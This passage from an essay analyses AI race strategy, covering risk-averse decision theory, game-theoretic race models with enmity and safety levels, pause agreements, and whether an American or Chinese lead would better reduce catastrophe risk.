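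Trade and learning can make a linear valuer act cautiously, but some people think caution is reasonable for its own sake. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve gives her 50 on average, but it seems rational for her to choose the first.

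Risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, allows this. It starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight, R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. A risk-neutral person uses R(p) = p. A moderately risk-averse person might use R(p) = p^1.5, which treats a 50 percent chance like a chance of about 35 percent. The second reserve would then be worth about 35 species to Sheila.

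With the same R and no diminishing returns, the person with 60 and 50 percent chances would value a coin toss for the future at 0.41, an even split at 0.44, and certain victory at 0.46. A more risk-averse person, with R(p) = p², would very slightly prefer the split to certain victory. So enough risk aversion can justify sharing where doubt alone can't.

Pettigrew also argues that people who decide for others should be cautious even if they like risk themselves. In one example, a climber is leading eight people, all roped together, and can't ask them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch below the summit. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree on how good it would be to reach the summit and how bad it would be to get injured. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the preferences of the most cautious deserve extra weight when a decision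 could seriously harm them. A government that raced on behalf of everyone would be making such a decision for billions of people.

But this kind of caution can favor human extinction. Pettigrew's model gives a long happy future a chance of one in 100,000 and an equally intense miserable one a chance of one in ten million. Ordinary expected value gives the happy future a hundred times the weight of the miserable one, but the risk-averse weighting R(p) = p^1.5 gives the miserable future nearly five times the weight of the happy one. A person who reasoned this way would rather fund a charity working for a painless end to humanity than one trying to prevent extinction.

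The result changes if the happy future is two or three times as good as the miserable one is bad, perhaps because it also contains great art and science. Pettigrew doesn't tell anyone to hasten extinction, and accepts that many readers will see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. The result is still a reason to doubt that risk aversion will settle the argument against racing, since someone whose greatest fear was a cruel dictatorship under the rival might accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it.

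In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao objects to moral risk aversion in general. In one example, one response to a disease outbreak has an even chance of saving all 1,000 patients or none, and another will certainly save 400. Many people would choose the second. But over a hundred such outbreaks, the risky response has a more than 97 percent chance of saving more people in total. Almost everyone would choose the risky response as a policy, and Zhao argues that single decisions should follow the policy one would prefer for the whole series.

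This argument is good for hospitals and charities but weaker for an AI race, because it needs the results of a series of decisions to average out. Zhao's series can include decisions of different kinds, so the race doesn't have to be repeated, but no other decision is likely to make up for losing most of the reachable universe.

Risk neutrality has its own difficulties. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It recommends risking enormous gains at very long odds for something even better, it recommends giving up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A linear valuer accepts the long odds, which is uncomfortable, but a risk-averse person must also accept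 at least one of the three.

### Caution about one's own contribution

Some people worry less about how the world will turn out than about whether they will have made it better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this difference-making risk aversion and distinguish it from ordinary risk aversion about how good the world is. It may explain why many donors spread their money over several charities, or choose a health charity that will probably help a few people over extinction-prevention work that will probably achieve nothing.

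For this kind of caution, whether V_O − V_R could be negative, meaning that the rival's future would be better, matters a great deal. Someone might be able to turn a certain Chinese victory into a certain American one, and might think that China has a 50 percent chance of having good values and America a 60 percent chance. If these chances are independent, helping America has a 30 percent chance of making the future better, a 20 percent chance of making it worse, and a 50 percent chance of changing nothing.

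This is an improvement of 0.1 on average. But a person who applied R(p) = p^1.5 to the difference they made would score helping at −0.12 and doing nothing at 0, so they would refuse to help even if helping required no sacrifice. If they applied the same R to the value of the world, they would score an American victory at 0.46 and a Chinese one at 0.35, so they would help.

People who want to avoid personally making things worse could help the American side without that worry if they were sure the American future would be at least as good as the rival's, even if they didn't know how much better it would be. At worst, their help would make no difference. Doubt about one's own side therefore affects these people most.

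Greaves and colleagues argue that this attitude isn't purely benevolent. Helping America in the example raises the chance of a good future from 50 to 60 percent and lowers the chance of a bad one by the same amount. Someone who cared only about how good the future is would have to prefer helping. A person who refuses also cares about whether a bad outcome would be their doing.

The attitude can also be self-defeating when several people share it. In one of the paper's cases, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If Rio and Renzo each want to be sure of making a difference, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives but do some harm, when the two risky projects would have saved the same number without any harm.

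Something similar could happen with work on the long-run future. One donor could fund a project that would help only if America won, and another could fund one that would help only if China won. Each donor would run a large risk of achieving nothing, but one of the two projects would be certain to help. If both donors insisted on a safer but less effective project, the future would be worse whoever won.

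In a related example, Catalina can improve her country's future after an election, but only as far as her relationship with the winning party allows. She cannot reliably estimate who will win. If she wants to be confident of her own influence, she should befriend both parties. If she instead dislikes uncertainty about how well the country will do, she should concentrate on the party that would govern worse, so that its victory would be less of a loss. Similarly, someone who is risk-averse about how the whole future goes might do more good by improving the rival's plans than by backing their own side.

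Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who still feel drawn to difference-making may want their own lives to be meaningful. They stop short of calling this wrong, and the wish is understandable. But it is a poor basis for a government's decision about everyone's future, partly because the decision then depends on what counts as doing nothing. If an American victory were already certain, and the choice were whether to hand victory to China instead, the person in the example would score that change at −0.32 and refuse it too, leaving the world on whichever course it was already taking.

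## What the discount does to the decision to race

The break-even risk applies when one side speeds up and the other carries on as before. In the running example, racing raised the first side's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If the rival sped up just as much, that chance would fall back to 50 percent and only the extra risk would remain. So it matters how the overlap discount changes the behaviour of both sides.

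*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that if everyone greatly values getting superintelligence first, there will be less time to work on alignment. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control because falling behind seemed worse. Presumably they would accept less risk if they valued first place less, and race models give some idea of how much less.

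### Hostility and safety in a simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

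When μ is low, cutting corners matters more than ability. If μ is 0.5, the least able team can beat the most able one by choosing a safety level more than 0.5 below the other's.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so the enmity, e, is again 1 − b.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is an improvement of e whenever the AI works, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

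s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 75 percent at an enmity of 1, 50 percent at 0.5, and zero at 0.25.

The danger is harder to remove if everyone knows everyone's capability. If the leading team is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it by being slightly more than Δ less careful. The second team's AI then works with probability of about s − Δ. If it holds back instead, the leader's attempt is worth s(1 − e) to it. The two options are equally good when s = Δ/e, so the leader can't be more careful than that without tempting the second team to overtake. Teams with nearly equal capability therefore take almost no precautions, even if they don't dislike each other much.

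In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three versions, again with two teams and μ = 0.5.

| What the teams know | e = 1 (b = 0) | e = 0.5 (b = 0.5) | e = 0.25 (b = 0.75) | e = 0.1 (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| Only their own | 83% | 78% | 73% | 70% |

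Low enmity helps surprisingly little in the bottom row. A team with almost no ability hardly ever wins, so its carelessness rarely causes harm, and it may as well drop its precautions for a slim chance of winning. A slightly better team then has to cut corners to stay ahead of it, and so on up to the best team. This chain needs only a little enmity to start.

Low enmity also reduces risk less when more teams compete. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the risk is still 60 percent at an enmity of 0.25 and disappears only when enmity falls to 0.1.

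Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Good evidence that b is high might also reduce it, at least among impartial people. But the zeros in the table are too optimistic to take literally, because no real team can make an AI completely safe just by deciding to.

### When only one side accepts the discount

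The model gives every team the same enmity, but an American government that accepted the overlap discount might face a Chinese government that didn't, or the other way round. The next table shows the results for a discounting team that faces a rival with an enmity of 1, using the first version of the model, in which nobody knows anyone's capability.

| Enmity of the discounting team | Its safety level | Its rival's safety level | Its chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
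|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 32% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 27% | 47% |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 22% | 38% |

The hostile team becomes more careful even though its values haven't changed, because it no longer has to cut as many corners to keep up. A team with an enmity of 0.25 also does better by its own values. The result is worth 0.38 to it in the second row, but would be worth 0.22 if it raced as hard as in the first. So a team gains by acting on the discount even if its rival doesn't, although it will lose about two races in three.

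In the last row, a team that doesn't care who wins still stops short of complete safety. It wants to win some of the time because its rival is less careful.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the second team's enmity matters, since that team must decide whether overtaking is worth the danger. An American discount would then not reduce the risk while America was ahead. If each side were equally likely to be ahead, and one had an enmity of 0.25 and the other 1, the risk would be about 62 percent.

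### Models that change the prize or the danger

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, drop two of the original model's assumptions. One is that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners helps a team less, and teams are generally more careful. The other is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each team relies partly on the other's and takes fewer of its own. When both teams' precautions count equally, μ is still 0.5 and the higher score still always wins, an enmity of 0.25 leaves a risk of 12.5 percent, where the original model gives zero. They also find that enmity does more damage when small advantages decide the race and when the loser's safety matters more.

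A government may face a simpler choice, between racing and pausing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Suppose the two states are impartial and equally capable, disaster is worth zero, and uncertainty about the technology is at the lower of the two levels the paper plots. Their formulas then imply that each state would pause if the other did when b is above about 0.61, and would pause even if the other raced when b is above about 0.90. Between those values, it is stable for both states to pause and also for both to race, so each has to decide whether it trusts the other to pause.

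If the loser gets nothing, these states are much harder to stop. A catastrophe would have to be about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good before they would join a pause, and about 8.9 times as bad before either would pause alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier result, in which the size of the disaster makes no difference at all. A developer compares deploying its AI now with letting its rival deploy. Both choices carry the same risk of ruin, so the cost of ruin cancels out. The developer goes ahead once the prize is larger than

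I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the AI is safe and S is the loser's share of the prize. If the loser got half, no prize would be large enough to make anyone hurry. The paper suggests a treaty that would share the winnings.

An impartial valuer gets something from a rival's success even without a treaty. Replacing the loser's share with b changes the threshold to I / ((1 − b)π), so at b = 0.9 the prize has to be ten times as large as at b = 0. The size of the disaster cancels out only if waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If a delay by one side gave both sides even a little more time for safety work, the size would matter again.

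A race can also follow almost directly from how a model defines success. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a state's security as its own AI capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its opponent's. The coefficient is positive, so every advance by the opponent counts as a loss, and a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. Armstrong and colleagues would call this an enmity above 1, a case their paper leaves out. A person who expects a Chinese future to be better than extinction would give China's success a positive value.

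Commercial competition is a different case. In Gan's model of AI development, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule on research spending would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Removing the contest for the commercial prize would close more than nine tenths of that gap, even if each lab still ignored the harm to the others.

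The overlap discount wouldn't end that contest. Even if a lab's directors agreed that a competitor would use the distant future just as well, they could still lose customers to that competitor. One lab's restraint would also achieve much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown.

### A simulation of racing China

One forum writer quantified the whole American decision with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain quantity and averages the results. Extinction has a value of 0, and a future in which an international project builds transformative AI has an average value of 1. The other averages were as follows.

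| Who builds the AI | Value if no disaster occurs | Risk of disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| America, after a race | 0.95 | 10% | 0.855 |
| China, after a race | 0.80 | 20% | 0.64 |
| China, with no American rival | 0.85 | 15% | 0.72 |
| An international project | 1 | 2% | 0.98 |

The writer expected the simulation to favour not racing, but racing came out ahead, 0.754 to 0.722. The values for China are high partly because the writer expects most governments to use space poorly.

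Given the averages, a race worth 0.754 means that America wins about 53 percent of the time. This is low for a country with a one-year lead, but the simulation draws each country's completion date separately from a range that spans decades, so the lead has little effect. In reality, the same technical obstacles would probably delay both countries, which would make the lead matter more. If America won 80 percent of races, racing would be worth 0.81.

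Most of the advantage of racing comes from the assumed difference in values. If all three national futures are worth 0.95, racing scores only slightly higher than not racing (0.811 versus 0.808).

They tie, even though a high b is supposed to be an argument against racing, because racing in this simulation doesn't raise the average risk. A Chinese project is riskier in a race than on its own, but the safer American project wins about half the time, so the average risk is 14.7 percent with a race and 15 percent without one. With the original values, adding 3.6 percentage points to both racing risks would cancel the advantage of racing.

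A higher overall risk doesn't have the same effect. The writer's own estimate of the risk from an American project in a race is about 55 percent, not 10. If the odds of disaster rise by the same factor in every case, racing still scores higher, at 0.33 to 0.29. The decision depends much more on how racing changes the danger than on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

Not racing also looks better if America uses the time to promote an international project. With a 10 percent chance of success, this option scores 0.748, just below racing, and with a 20 percent chance it scores 0.774. The writer therefore gives 20 percent as the chance at which not racing becomes the better option, but the simulation tried only 10 and 20 percent. The average scores imply that the two options are equal at about 12 percent. If America would win 80 percent of races, this break-even chance rises to about 35 percent.

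### How each side's choice affects the other's

The strongest criticism of the simulation is that China's behaviour doesn't respond to America's. A commenter argued that if both governments would prefer slow development, they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both went slowly. The writer agreed that the simulation lacked this and didn't know how to include it.

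Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on b. Suppose China is willing to join an international project, but America could instead race ahead unopposed and create a future worth 0.9 after allowing for the risk of disaster. The table compares an impartial American with a hostile one who sees no value in a Chinese future and counts an international project as half American. The other figures come from the simulation.

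| America's choice | Impartial, if China cooperates | Impartial, if China races | Hostile, if China cooperates | Hostile, if China races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Race | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The hostile American should race whether or not China does. If the Chinese government were equally hostile, both countries would race, and America would get 0.45 when it could have had 0.49. China would do even worse, because its project is less likely to win and more likely to end in disaster. The impartial American should race only if China does. Two impartial governments could still race, but only if they mistrusted each other, and inspectors could reduce that mistrust.

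The rivals might also have many chances to react to each other. Some commenters replied that if both sides know when the game will end, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, or therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. Others pointed out that real governments don't know how many rounds there will be, and may simply treat others as they have been treated.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, a disaster could end both firms' profits. If that danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, waiting for safety research to catch up is an equilibrium, but both firms racing at full speed is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

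These firms care only about their own profits. According to the paper, they would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else, as an impartial valuer would. Secrecy makes holding back harder, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Even a pause that starts well may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a verified pause between two countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarted its research would need less and less time to reach the frontier. The other country would have less time to respond, so more monitoring would be needed to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth its cost for about 19 months. That period would be nearly 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the agreement would never be worthwhile if monitoring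 cost twice as much.

Gan holds each country's payoffs fixed. But a country that accepted the overlap discount would gain less from cheating and lose less if the other side cheated, so a pause between two such countries might last with less monitoring.

### What a lead is still good for

Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would let a country slow down for safety work. A country can want a lead for that reason without wanting to decide how distant galaxies are used. One commenter who favours an American lead said the chance to slow down mattered somewhat more to them than how bad a Chinese future would be, but that they might change their mind within six months.

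In Gan's model, a country six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because about four fifths of the follower's early progress comes from copying the leader, and the follower has less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

The extra time is useful only if the leader spends it on safety. There is some evidence that people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were ahead chose unsafe development less often than those who were behind. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis of a game. The finding also suggests that a large American lead could make China more reckless.

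A lead allows more safety when the country behind accepts the discount. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where all teams know each other's capabilities, a lead of 0.1 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.1 if the second team's enmity is 1. If that enmity is 0.1, the same lead allows complete safety. So an American who wants to use a lead for safety has a reason to make losing less frightening for China.

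Some precautions barely reduce a lead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the safety rules then under discussion, counting staff time and delay, would cost about 1 percent as much as training a leading model. The next set of proposals, which included outside audits and checks on the location of chips, might add another 1 percent. If these rough estimates are anywhere near right, even someone with a very low b should accept the rules.

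The other main reason to want a lead is that the two countries might not be equally careful. Suppose a Chinese project would carry a 20 percent risk of disaster and an American one 10 percent, as in the simulation. In the running example with b = 0.9, the break-even risk then rises from 2.8 points to 5.5. Even if b is 1, it rises from zero to 3 points.

In a forum discussion of what makes a Chinese victory bad, one participant attributed perhaps two fifths of the harm to a greater risk of AI takeover and three fifths to a worse far future if no takeover happened. Someone who accepted this split but thought the two countries' futures would be equally good would still have the greater takeover risk to worry about. But the same participant pointed out that China is more likely to win if the race is close, and a close race is more dangerous whoever wins. Some of the extra takeover risk may therefore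 come from racing, and America wouldn't avoid that part by racing harder.

Believing that one's own side is safer can also make a race worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the resulting motive a "saviour premium". It equals the harm a disaster would do multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of building a safe AI, so the people who fear disaster most have the most reason to hurry. The paper lists Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk among those who have justified their own projects in this way, though at most one of them can be running the safest project.

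It isn't clear that America would be more careful than China. The simulation's author gave China the higher risk because people there seem to discuss alignment less, but kept it to at most 20 percent in a race. This was partly because success at alignment may depend more on how hard it is than on who works on it. The author also thought that if Xi became convinced of the danger, the Chinese state could act on it fairly coherently, whereas in America the issue would immediately become partisan. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. adds that if the intelligence of the governing class matters, the CCP seems to have the American government "beat hands down".

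An essay from June 2026 argues that China may be more willing than the United States to slow down. The CCP is determined to stay in power, and an AI that nobody controls would threaten its rule. China has also put other goals ahead of speed. When the United States lifted a ban on selling it Nvidia's H200 chips, China turned them down, apparently to protect its own chip industry. It has also publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, and these protections make AI less profitable. American labs ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause.

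None of this proves that China would stop at the decisive moment. Its leaders may be turning down foreign chips only because they expect a long race and want to be self-sufficient. Officials in authoritarian states often hide problems from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl, and the essay accepts that a Chinese whistleblower would have to warn the Party privately and hope that it listened. It also concedes that American labs seem more careful about safety. American attitudes may be changing too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea.

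If China turned out to be more careful, the safety argument for an American lead would become an argument against it. With a 15 percent risk from an American project, a 10 percent risk from a Chinese one and b at 0.95, an American victory would be worth 0.85 and a Chinese victory 0.855.
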